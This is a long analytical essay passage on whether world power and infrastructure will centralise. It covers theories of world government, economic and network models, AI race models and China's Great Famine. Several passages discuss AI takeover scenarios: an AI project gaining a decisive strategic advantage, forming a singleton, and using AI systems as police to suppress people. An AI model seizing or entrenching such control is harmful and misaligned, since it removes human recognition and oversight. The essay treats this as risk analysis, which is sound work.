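Realists in international relations hold that states put their own security first because no higher power will protect them. Most realists expect this to continue indefinitely, but after Hiroshima some decided that it couldn't. Thomas Hobbes had argued in the seventeenth century that people need a government because even the weak can kill the strong. States could manage without a common ruler because they were harder to kill than people, but nuclear weapons removed that difference. James Burnham wrote in 1947 that nuclear weapons would either destroy civilisation or lead to a world empire with sole control of them.

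This view, "nuclear one-worldism", dominated the debate about the bomb from about 1945 to 1960, according to *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024). Its supporters widely expected a nuclear war soon unless states changed the world order. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts that Albert Einstein campaigned for an immediate world state, and that a US Senate subcommittee was still considering motions in favour of world federalism in 1950. But the campaign had been losing ground since the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic weapons failed in 1946. Few states would trust their safety to a world government while others had atomic bombs or could soon build them. Around 1960 two leading realists, Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, concluded that a world state had become logically necessary, but they did not know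 how to get the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed going to war with the Soviet Union to bring one about.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks the one-worlders were right that the world was heading towards a single state but wrong that fear would bring it about. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) points out that a state which starts a nuclear war can expect to be destroyed in it. Nuclear states can therefore deter one another, and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Hobbes's argument is also a better reason to keep a government than an account of how to create one. People can safely obey an existing government because it makes everyone else obey too, but without one, whoever disarms first is at the mercy of the rest.

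### The struggle for recognition

Wendt's solution is to argue that people and groups want recognition as well as security. To recognise someone is to accept them as a subject with rights, whom others may not kill or use as they please. People sometimes die for recognition, which is hard to explain if they care only about security. A powerful group can demand recognition without returning it, but Wendt follows the philosopher Hegel in thinking that this can't last. The people it looks down on will resist, and suppressing them takes a lot of resources. Rulers also gain little from the respect of people they think have no dignity.

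He then describes how this desire could carry the world through five stages. At first, states do not recognise one another and try to conquer each other. When evenly matched states wear each other out, they agree to respect one another's sovereignty, as European states did in 1648, but they still fight limited wars. Those wars kill people whose countries are no longer in danger of disappearing, and arms races make the wars steadily more destructive, so states learn to settle disputes peacefully. Peaceful states are still exposed to any rogue that rejects the arrangement, so they promise to defend one another. But each state keeps the right to withdraw its promise and to decide alone that it may kill outsiders, and only a world state, the fifth stage, can take that right away.

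The great powers have the least to gain from this last step, but Wendt argues that destructive weapons will spread to small states and private groups, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, until even the strongest countries would be safer under laws that bind everyone.

Wendt is less definite about timing. In a January 2003 draft, he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years. In the article published that December, he changed the guess to "100–200(?) years" and said that his argument did not depend on it. Wendt (2015) returned to the thesis in a public talk.

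Wendt's world state would centralise control over organised violence but could leave almost everything else decentralised. Countries could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics, and even their armies, provided that a common body could command those armies against an aggressor. He suggests that a completed European Union, extended to the whole planet, would qualify. His argument does not imply that countries would use the same technology or rely on the same suppliers.

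It is hard to say what would prove Wendt wrong, because his theory allows for any number of setbacks. If the Axis powers had conquered the world in the 1940s, he writes, either their subjects would have broken away and restarted the process, or the conquerors would have recognised them and completed it. He also counts the break-up of the colonial empires as support, since in his theory peoples must gain recognition before they can willingly join something larger. He proposes some tests, such as whether political units have merged over the past 3,000 years and whether computer simulations of rival states produce the same pattern, but admits that none would be decisive. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon and Wendt (2005) debated whether the theory leaves enough room for human choice.

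Wendt also uses "inevitable" in a narrow sense. In a footnote he accepts that an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could stop the process, much as an embryo can die before it becomes an adult. People who worry about catastrophe are worried about this exception. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If the risk per century stayed at that level for the 200 years that Wendt's process might take, the chance of such a disaster before a world state formed would be about 31%.

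### Trade, institutions and democracy

Liberals in international relations (the word has little to do with party politics) expect unity to grow out of ordinary cooperation. Trade makes war more expensive, and countries that trade heavily need common rules and a way to settle disputes. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed pooling French and German coal and steel so that war between them would become "materially impossible". Robert Keohane, a political scientist, argued that international institutions survive because they are hard to set up, and states find it easier to keep using them than to renegotiate everything. Other liberals add that democracies rarely fight each other, so the spread of democracy would let countries disarm.

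Jebari and Adler expect that if all this continued, the world would become something like a global European Union, with states so closely connected that they could hardly fight one another. Control would remain divided among them, but they would depend on many of the same institutions and markets.

Jebari and Adler reply to four objections to their forecast, some better than others. The philosopher David Thorstad doubted that a world government would reduce extinction risk very much. The United States already has an incentive to protect the 4.2% of humanity who live there, and a government responsible for everyone would have an incentive only about twenty times as strong. Jebari and Adler answer well that the main benefit is the absence of rival powers, which rules out great-power wars and arms races however much the rulers care about extinction.

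Jebari and Adler are less convincing on whether such a system would last. Their evidence is mostly that the theorists who predict it also believe it would be stable, but those theorists contradict one another. If Wendt is right, the liberal union is only a stage on the way to a world state, because its members could still leave and rearm. Jebari and Adler's claim that liberal democracy has no serious ideological rival rests partly on a 2012 essay by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, which is old evidence for a forecast made in 2025.

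To judge whether unity might come too late, they extrapolate from the growth of international institutions and of trade, which rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. They estimate that unity would take "a few centuries", provided that the liberals are right that trade leads towards it.

The last objection comes from John Mearsheimer, a realist who thinks no state can dominate the world because armies cannot easily cross oceans to conquer other great powers. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks have made oceans less of a barrier. That is true, but defenders can use most of these technologies too, and the ability to strike a country falls far short of the ability to govern it. Mearsheimer also argues that states won't hand their sovereignty to institutions that powerful members use for their own ends. Jebari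 and Adler note that liberals dispute this but say no more, although their peaceful route to unity depends on the liberals being right.

### Why countries stay small

In one economic theory, the trade that liberals rely on divides the world further. Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, start from the trade-off that a larger country spreads the cost of services such as courts and defence over more taxpayers, but its government has to choose among more varied demands.

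A simplified version of the model shows how this determines the number of countries. People are spread evenly along a line, each wanting slightly different policies from their neighbours, and each government's policies best suit the people in the middle of its territory. Running a government costs 1 unit, whatever its size. If one government ruled the whole line, the mismatch between its policies and people's wishes would cause a further loss of 100 units in total. With N equal-sized countries, the loss from mismatch falls to 100/N, so the combined total is N + 100/N. This is lowest with ten countries, at 20 units. The total is 101 units with either one world state or a hundred small states.

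Trade matters because a small country in a world without open trade has a small market, which makes it poorer. Suppose this loss accounts for three-quarters of the unit that each extra country costs. If open trade removes the loss, an extra country costs only a quarter of a unit, and the best number of countries rises from ten to twenty. Alesina and Spolaore's model likewise implies that economic integration increases the number of countries. It also implies that democratisation leads to secessions, and that the world usually ends up with more countries than would be efficient. People far from a country's centre pay the same taxes as everyone else for policies that suit them less, so they have a reason to leave even if those who remain then have to pay more. *On the Number and Size of Nations* allows that a suitable compensation system could prevent this.

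On this reasoning, a world state could still be the best arrangement, but only if separate countries were extremely expensive. In the example, one state beats two only if each government costs more than 50 units. The nuclear one-worlders in effect believed that the danger of war had made separate countries at least that costly. Spolaore's *The Economics of Political Borders* lists conflict and war among the forces that shape borders, alongside efficiency, voting and rulers who enrich themselves. AI could favour small countries by making administration cheap, or large ones by requiring defences that only a huge economy could afford.

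Trade growth is therefore poor evidence for a world government. The liberals and the economists can both be right about trade growth if countries share markets and rules but stay politically separate, or even split up. Many Scottish nationalists, for example, have wanted Scotland to leave the United Kingdom and belong to the European Union. Scotland would then be free of London's control and still have access to a large market.

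### Why rivals combine against the strongest

Balance-of-power theory explains why nobody unites the world by force. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others arm or form alliances against it. In Wendt's summary of the political scientist Robert Jervis, each state responds to the nearest threat, and the balance emerges without anyone planning it. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the best-known modern version of the theory, thought balancing would keep the world divided into independent states.

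The theory has limits. If one state has 40% of the world's military power, the rest can stop it only if most of them join together, and each would prefer to let the others do the fighting. If it has 60%, even all the others together can't stop it, although they might still deter it with nuclear weapons. A coalition also needs time to notice the threat, agree on a response and build up its forces. Europe's great powers usually had years to do this, but a coalition against the owner of a rapidly improving AI might have much less time.

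### One project or many

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could get so far ahead that nobody could resist it. He called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. He thought it might come from an intelligence explosion, in which an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and the improved version is even better at making improvements.

In Bostrom's model of this process, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. The effort grows slowly while people do the research, but once the AI does most of the research, the effort grows with the AI's ability. Ability then grows exponentially if improvements stay equally hard to find, and faster if they get easier. If they get harder in proportion to ability, the two effects cancel and ability grows linearly.

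Whether the leader can dominate depends on how this speed compares with its lead. A project that is six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if AI ability doubles every year, 64 times as capable if it doubles every month, and tens of millions of times as capable if it doubles every week. Bostrom observed that leaders in past races for strategic technologies were typically months or years ahead. He concluded that if the explosion took only days or weeks, one project would probably finish before any other had begun, whereas if it took decades, several would probably go through it together.

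A project with such an advantage would still have to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not follow Russell's advice. Bostrom thought an AI might be less hesitant than a human government, because it could have fewer internal disagreements and might be more willing than people are to gamble everything on one attempt. If it acted, it would create a singleton, probably with copies of one system running much of the world. That would centralise control and infrastructure and make the world's systems highly uniform.

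Hanson has argued against this picture since a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, including in his response to Bostrom's book. He thinks ability consists of many tools and pieces of knowledge and grows through small improvements by many different teams, though people talk about intelligence as if it were one thing that a single insight could multiply. The world economy already uses its inventions to make better inventions, but no single workshop has outgrown the rest of it. Britain led the Industrial Revolution, but other countries soon built factories of their own. To gain a decisive advantage, one AI project would have to improve faster than all the others combined, while they traded with each other and copied whatever worked.

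AI's development so far gives each of them some support. A single large model can write software, translate and answer medical questions, so AI ability is less piecemeal than Hanson suggests. But several companies have built such models, largely by similar methods, which fits his view of copying. Neither fact shows what would happen once AI did most of the research. Rivals might use their own AIs to copy faster. If ability doubled every month but the leader's head start shrank from six months to two weeks, the leader would again be only about 1.4 times as capable as the next project.

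### How many AI companies the market can support

Even without an intelligence explosion, ordinary economics could leave a few companies in control of AI. Training a leading model is expensive, but serving each additional customer is cheap. Suppose training costs $10 billion and running the model for every customer in the world costs another $10 billion. One company could supply the whole market for $20 billion. Five companies that each trained their own model would together spend $60 billion to provide the same service. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve it more cheaply than several can.

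The number of companies that survive depends on how training costs compare with revenue. If each developer spends $10 billion on training, and customers pay $30 billion more than it costs to run the models, at most three developers can recover their training costs. If competition lowers prices until only $20 billion is left, one of them has to drop out. A larger market doesn't necessarily support more developers, because if revenue, running costs and training costs all rise tenfold, the limit is still three.

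AI-assisted research strengthens the leader further. A company can use its best model to design the next one before rivals have access to anything as good, and customer revenue pays for more experiments. A small lead could then grow, even if nobody came close to a decisive strategic advantage.

Imitation works in the other direction, towards more developers. Researchers change jobs and publish their methods, and a rival can train its own model on a leading model's answers. If copying cuts the cost of a nearly equal model from $10 billion to $1 billion, the market can support many more developers. These developers also benefit if customers can switch easily, for instance because different models accept the same kinds of request. Switching becomes harder once a model has learned a company's procedures or holds years of its records.

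Very fast copying might not last, however. If a new model earns $1 billion a month above its running costs and rivals match it after six months, it will have earned back only $6 billion of the $10 billion spent on training. Its developer may then stop building such expensive models, or keep the best ones for its own research and sell weaker versions. Keeping the best models private would make copying harder and restore the advantage of being first.

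A monopoly in AI centralises infrastructure, but it does not give the supplier rule over the world, because a government can still regulate the company, break it up or take it over. The company would gain central control only if it could defy its own government. Conversely, a market with many developers may still be highly uniform if they compete by copying one another.

### What would count against each theory

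| Theory | What it expects | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early nuclear one-worldism | Central control of weapons, or ruin | Rival nuclear states avoid nuclear war for generations without a common authority, as they have since 1949 |
| Struggle for recognition | Central control of organised violence | States live for centuries as secure equals without giving up the right to fight, or an unequal empire lasts just as long |
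| Liberal theory of trade and institutions | Shared institutions and markets, with divided control | Trade and common institutions deepen, but the great powers arm against each other as much as before |
| Size of nations | Many governments in shared markets | Decades of freer trade lead countries to merge, or rising trade barriers lead them to split |
| Balance of power | Divided control | States that could still stop a would-be hegemon join it instead |
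| Decisive strategic advantage | Central control, shared infrastructure and uniformity | AI does most AI research, and rivals still keep up with the leader |
| Hanson's dispersed progress | Divided control, with uniformity where developers copy | One project pulls steadily away from rivals that have similar computers and staff |
| Natural monopoly in AI | Centralised infrastructure | Training costs rise faster than revenue, but the number of leading developers does not fall |

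Evidence about the AI theories could arrive within years, long before anyone could judge Wendt's. That evidence could also change his argument. He expects a conqueror's empire to fall because its subjects demand recognition and suppressing them takes too many resources. A project that won a decisive advantage could use AI systems as police and soldiers. Suppression would then take few resources, and the ruler would not need human troops, who might sympathise with the people they were ordered to suppress. The subjects would still want recognition, but they might be unable to force the ruler to grant it.

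## Mathematical models of networks and races

The hundred-unit example used assumed values for how often a failure spreads and how likely each unit is to fail. Network models can show how the pattern of connections affects spread. Race models address each unit's own chance of failing by predicting how much care rival developers will take.

### A star and a ring

A network consists of nodes, such as computers or power stations, and the links between them. Suppose ten data centres exchange messages. In a star, one data centre is a hub linked to each of the other nine, which are not linked to one another. In a ring, each data centre is linked to its two neighbours. A simple way to measure damage is to remove a node and count how many of the others remain in the largest connected part.

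| What fails | Largest connected part of the star | Largest connected part of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| One node at random | 9 nodes (90% chance) or 1 node (10% chance), an average of 8.2 | 9 nodes |
| The best-connected node | 1 node | 9 nodes (all are equally well connected) |
| The worst possible pair | 1 node | 4 nodes |

The star does almost as well as the ring against random faults. But an intelligent adversary, human or AI, will attack the hub, and then no two of the remaining data centres can communicate. The adversary would have to disable two data centres on opposite sides of the ring to do serious damage to it.

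People still build star networks because a message can cross the star in at most two steps, whereas it may need five to get halfway round the ring. The owners can also spend their whole security budget on guarding one hub.

### How much redundancy is enough

The engineer Paul Baran wanted a communication network that could survive a nuclear attack. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), he compared centralised networks like the star with distributed ones, in which each station has links to its neighbours and can pass on their messages. He counted a station as surviving only if it was intact and still connected to the largest group of other intact stations.

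Baran measured a network's redundancy as the ratio of its links to the smallest number that would connect every station, so a network with twice the minimum has a redundancy level of two. He then simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, 18 on each side. A level of about three was enough to withstand very heavy attacks with almost no loss beyond the destroyed stations. That would be roughly 970 links, compared with a minimum of 323. Adding more links helped little. Each network also had a breaking point, beyond which a slightly heavier attack made it deteriorate rapidly.

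He also considered a cleverer attacker, who tries to cut the network in two by destroying 32 links along a line through it. If each weapon has a 50% chance of destroying its target, the attacker must aim nine weapons at each link, 288 in total, to have a better than 90% chance of cutting them all. The larger half would still contain almost 50% of the stations. An attacker could do far more damage to a star network with far fewer weapons by destroying its centre.

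The extra links help only if stations can use them freely. When Baran limited each pair of stations to three fixed routes, instead of letting messages take any route that still worked, even slightly unreliable stations or links caused a marked loss of communication. Stations therefore have to choose routes themselves as conditions change. In the terms used for AI and governments, decentralising the infrastructure helped much less without also decentralising some of the control.

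In an earlier paper, *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962), Baran wrote that a proportional increase in components can increase reliability exponentially, provided that the components are disrupted roughly independently of one another. Bombs that each hit one station come close to meeting this condition, but a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in software that all 324 stations use, would violate it.

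### Networks with hubs

Baran could choose the shape of his network, but most large networks grow without a designer. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, studied a model in which new nodes join one at a time and are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. This produces a "scale-free" network, in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have many. A network can thus come to depend on a handful of nodes without anyone planning it.

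They compared this scale-free network with a random network, in which most nodes have about the same number of links. Both had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so the average node had four links. When 5% of the nodes failed at random, the average number of steps between the remaining nodes of the scale-free network did not change, because nearly all the failed nodes had carried little traffic between others. When the best-connected 5% failed instead, the average number of steps doubled. The scale-free network broke into small pieces once about 18% of its nodes had been removed, starting with the best-connected.

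Real networks behaved similarly. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each itself a network, removing a random 2.5% of nodes did not change the distances between the rest. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled those distances, and removing about 3%, or fewer than 200 nodes, broke the map into disconnected pieces. The map is about 25 years old, so these figures are a poor guide to today's Internet, but they show that the weakness is not limited to artificial models.

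*Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, gives the breaking point of a random network as 1 − 1/k, where k is the average number of links per node. With an average of four links per node, the network breaks up when 75% of its nodes have failed at random. At that point, the average node has one working neighbour left out of four, so a path that reaches a node often has no way to continue. Scale-free networks can lose even more nodes. *Network robustness and fragility* calculates that a network with roughly the Internet's distribution of links would hold together after a random loss of more than 80% of its nodes.

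The review finds that targeted removal breaks up both random and scale-free networks sooner than random failure does, and the scale-free network soonest. This corrects an earlier report by Albert and colleagues that it made little difference to the random network whether nodes failed at random or in order of how many links they had. Spreading links evenly therefore reduces an attacker's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Keeping the layout of a hub-based network secret may not help much either. In *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, an attacker who is only slightly more likely to hit well-connected nodes than others, as might happen with very little knowledge of the network, can still destroy it by removing comparatively few nodes.

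### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. If AI systems in data centres ran the grid that supplied those data centres, the two would depend on each other in the same way. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models how failures spread between two networks that depend on each other.

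The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Each node in A and its partner in B depend on each other, so if either fails, both do. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest part of its own network. When some nodes in A fail at random, their partners in B fail too. These losses cut other nodes off from the largest part of B, so those nodes also fail, along with their partners in A. That cuts off more nodes in A, and the failures continue back and forth until no more nodes fail or none are left.

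Suppose both networks are random, with an average of four links per node, and 40% of the nodes in A fail. If A stood alone, about 53% of its original nodes would still be working in one connected piece. With B attached, the equations give a working share of 53% after the first round of disconnections, 43% after the second, 39% after the third and 36% after the fourth. The decline slows for a while but continues until both networks are in fragments.

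A single random network survives if more than 1/k of its nodes remain, while the interdependent pair survives only if more than 2.4554/k remain. With four links per node (k = 4), the single network survives the loss of up to 75% of its nodes, but the pair survives the loss of only about 39%.

The pair also fails with less warning. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, explains that a single network's largest part shrinks smoothly to nothing as the damage increases, whereas interdependent networks collapse abruptly. In the example, an initial loss of 38% leaves about 37% of the system working, but an initial loss of 39% leaves essentially none. An operator who had seen the system keep working after a 35% loss could easily believe it would do so after a 40% loss.

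Hubs help a single network withstand random faults because they hold it together and are seldom hit. They lose this advantage in the interdependent pair, where a hub in A may depend on a poorly connected node in B and fails as soon as B loses that node. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, the pair can withstand less random damage when the links are shared more unequally among the nodes.

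Their model makes every node depend completely on a partner, but dependence in most real systems is weaker. Hospitals have generators, and many power stations can run for a time without outside instructions. A world could keep its grid and its AI closely linked and still avoid much of this danger if each could run without the other for a few weeks.

### Links that share losses

Links can also protect, since a neighbour may be able to help. Economists have studied this trade-off most carefully for banks, which lend to each other. If a bank cannot repay its debts, its creditors lose money and may fail in turn. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that many links between banks can make such chains of failures more or less likely, depending on the size of the loss.

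In their model, each of n banks normally earns an amount a and owes an amount v to outsiders such as depositors, who get paid before other banks do. Each bank therefore has a − v to spare, and all of them together have n(a − v). Suppose one bank suffers a loss smaller than n(a − v), and the banks owe each other enough for trouble to spread. The safest arrangement is then for every bank to borrow equally from all the others, in which case only the bank that suffered the loss fails. The most dangerous arrangement is a ring, in which each bank borrows from just one other. If the loss is larger than n(a − v), the fully linked system becomes as bad as the ring, and every bank in it fails.

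With ten banks that each have $10 million to spare, the threshold is $100 million. The table shows how many banks would fail after a loss just below or just above it.

| Arrangement of ten banks | Failures after a $75 million loss | Failures after a $120 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank borrows equally from all the others | 1 | 10 |
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

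In the fully linked system, the first bank covers $10 million of the $75 million loss and the other nine lose about $7.2 million each, which they can afford. If the loss is $120 million, the other nine lose about $12.2 million each, and all the banks fail. Two separate groups do worse with the smaller loss, because five banks have only $50 million to spare between them. With the larger loss, separating the groups saves half the system, and the first bank's depositors bear most of the loss that its group cannot cover.

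If p banks are hit at once, the threshold for each loss falls to n(a − v)/p, so two simultaneous losses of $60 million would also bring down all ten banks in the fully linked system. Banks also have little reason to choose the safest pattern of links on their own. In a working paper that preceded the article, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013) showed that a bank considers how its failure would affect its immediate creditors but ignores the consequences further along the network.

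This supports building a world of loosely linked groups if people mainly fear very large disasters, and a closely linked one if they mainly fear frequent small ones. Whether it applies to AI depends on what travels along the links. A financial loss gets smaller when nine banks share it, and so does an electricity shortage when nine neighbouring grids help out. A computer virus doesn't get smaller as it spreads, so for dangers that copy themselves, more links don't make everyone safer even when losses are small.

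### Racing to the precipice

The network models assume that an initial failure has already happened. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry affects the likelihood of that first failure. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

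The situation is described by three numbers: the number of teams, n, the importance of skill, μ, and enmity, e. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is 1, the weakest possible team could catch up with the strongest by abandoning all precautions, but when μ is 6, doing so would close only a sixth of the gap. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

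In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds the same amount to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

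With private information, each team knows only its own skill, and less skilled teams take more risk. When every team knows every other team's skill, the winner's safety depends on how close the second-best team is. The table gives the chance of disaster that the model's formulas imply when enmity is 0.5.

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
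| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but there are two exceptions. One is when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Adding teams then does not increase the danger until there are more than μ/e of them. For example, with μ at 6 and enmity (e) at 0.5, up to twelve teams would all choose complete safety.

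The other exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. In the table, going from two teams to five then reduces the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only teams with little skill take risks, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With two teams, those in the bottom quarter of the skill range take risks, and the chance that both are there is 1 in 16. With five teams, the added competition leads everyone in the bottom half to take risks, but the chance that all five are there is only 1 in 32, and the winner is then likely to be near the top of that half, where teams take smaller risks. Five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8 at this level of enmity, or about 7.3 at an enmity of 1.

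Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing hostility between them. They think splitting up teams would be useful only in very specific situations. They also conclude, surprisingly, that information is dangerous, because the risk is always at least as high when teams know their own skill or everyone's as when they know no team's skill.

A serious limitation of the model is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, because the race ends when one team finishes. This assumption is reasonable if the first powerful AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. But if five companies finish within a year and each system could do terrible harm, the risks add up much as they do in the hundred-unit example. The model then understates the danger of having many teams.

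### Races in which rivals can stop

Economists have since built models in which developers can observe each other and change their decisions. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that Armstrong and colleagues had each team choose its safety level only once, so their model did not consider whether rivals can observe each other over time. In the newer model, firms earn more as their own technology improves and less as their rivals' technology improves, but all face the same risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if its rivals also stop.

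This changes the conclusion about information. A firm that can see that its rival has stopped can safely stop as well. If it cannot see clearly, the firms end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first. In the older model, ignorance makes the race safer because teams that don't know how close it is have less reason to cut corners, whereas in the newer one it is harmful because firms that cannot check on each other cannot rely on an agreement. Knowing how close the race is differs from knowing whether a rival has stopped, so a world of many developers might be safest if they could verify each other's restraint without learning exactly who is ahead.

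*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two firms would agree to slow down, a question prompted by a call to do so from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Equally advanced firms both pause if they are only slightly ahead of what is safe, but race if they are far ahead. This is probably because firms that are far ahead would have to give up years of profit before a pause made anyone safe. If so, cooperation is easiest early on, when the danger still looks small. Racing remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

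*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. A misaligned AI would harm the winner and the losers of a race alike, so a developer who expects a rival to release an equally dangerous system anyway faces the same catastrophe whether or not it goes first. A larger catastrophe, which would normally be a stronger reason to wait, then has no effect on the developer's decision, and only the prize for winning matters. But if the developer's restraint would make its rival stop too, the size of the catastrophe counts in favour of waiting again, as in *Racing to Ruin*.

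*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows how self-interest could lead two countries to favour a moratorium on superintelligence. A country that wins safely gets 1, and a country that loses safely gets 1 − W, so W measures much the same thing as enmity. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If two evenly matched countries both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. When W is above 0.15, a country that breaks the agreement can expect at most 0.85, even if racing guarantees victory. As long as W is below 0.3, neither country gains by racing while the other pauses. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing, so pausing is worth only 0.5 and a country that could be sure of winning would race.

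These results concern two rivals, and restraint would be harder with more. If each developer has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, there is a 90% chance that two will both keep it but only a 60% chance that all ten of a group of ten will. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. So the newer models generally strengthen the case against having many developers, unless those developers can monitor one another.

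Experiments give a rough check on whether people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development at three levels of risk. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. In a race among ten developers, up to nine are behind at any time, which is another reason to expect races with more competitors to be more dangerous.

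*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play races of this kind between two or more companies. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step at a cost, and an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and increased its risk of a setback. The language models' strategies were more extreme than people's and varied less. If rival developers all took advice from similar AIs, they might therefore all race or all hold back. But setbacks affected only the company in the lead, so the game can't show how people or AIs would act if a mistake could kill everyone.

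### What the models leave out

The attackers in the network models are not very intelligent. The one that Albert and colleagues simulated works through the nodes in order of how many links they have and never reacts to what happens. A human or AI adversary could watch how messages move after the first strike and attack the new routes, or wait until one network is already short of spare capacity. It might also ignore the links and attack the software that every node runs. Defenders can also adapt by hiding their most important nodes or changing which ones carry the traffic.

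In these models, a failed node never recovers, although engineers usually start restoring a real network within hours. Repair matters most when a cascade moves slowly. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the number of rounds in a cascade rises steeply as the initial damage approaches the critical amount, so cascades near that point leave the most time to intervene if each round takes hours or days. Between computer systems, a round might take less than a second, which would leave little time for repair.

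For AI, the most important omission from these models is that a node can do harm without breaking. A power station, a soldier or a copy of an AI model can work perfectly and obey a bad order. Suppose an attacker takes over the hub of the ten-node star and orders the other nine nodes to shut down their cooling systems. By the usual measure the network is undamaged, because no link has broken, but those links carry the order to all nine nodes.

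A node that refuses an order of this kind and does not pass it on affects the order's spread in the same way that a broken node affects ordinary messages, so a network that keeps working when nodes break will also keep spreading the order when nodes refuse. In a random network with an average of four links per node, about 75% of the nodes would have to refuse to stop the order from reaching a large part of the network. In a scale-free network, even more would have to refuse if they were scattered at random, but the order would not get far if the hubs refused it.

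## Historical cases of central control and of divided power

A harmful order can spread through a network even when every part is working properly. In the autumn of 1959, village leaders across China handed over the grain the central government demanded, even where this left their own people too little to eat. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959–61, more than in any other famine in history.

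### China's rigid grain quotas

The government controlled the production, distribution and consumption of food. It had banned private grain stores and private markets, and it stopped peasants from moving to places with more food. If the government made a mistake, peasants had few other ways to get food.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that even after the government had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside kept about 2,330 calories per person per day. That is almost three times the 804 calories they estimate people needed, on average, to stay alive. So the famine happened because some places had far less food than others. During the famine, regions that grew more food per person had higher death rates, which was not true in other years.

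Meng and colleagues attribute this to the way the government set its quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota in advance, using production figures that were often two or more years old, and tried to take all the grain beyond what the region needed. When the harvest was bad, the productive regions lost the most grain but still owed the full quota. They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food.

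| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Left to eat after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat after a bad harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

After the bad harvest, the country still has 336 tons and needs 300. Sharing them equally would give each place 112 tons. Under the fixed quota, region A goes hungry although it grew the most.

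The government fixed quotas in advance because local leaders sometimes under-reported their harvests to keep grain and sometimes over-reported them to win promotion, and a fixed quota gave them less reason to lie. But it also left the centre unable to respond to bad news. About seven people made nearly all procurement decisions, and Mao cut their meetings from twice a week to six times a year. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine in July 1959, the other leaders did not act on it. A systematic response began only in the summer of 1960.

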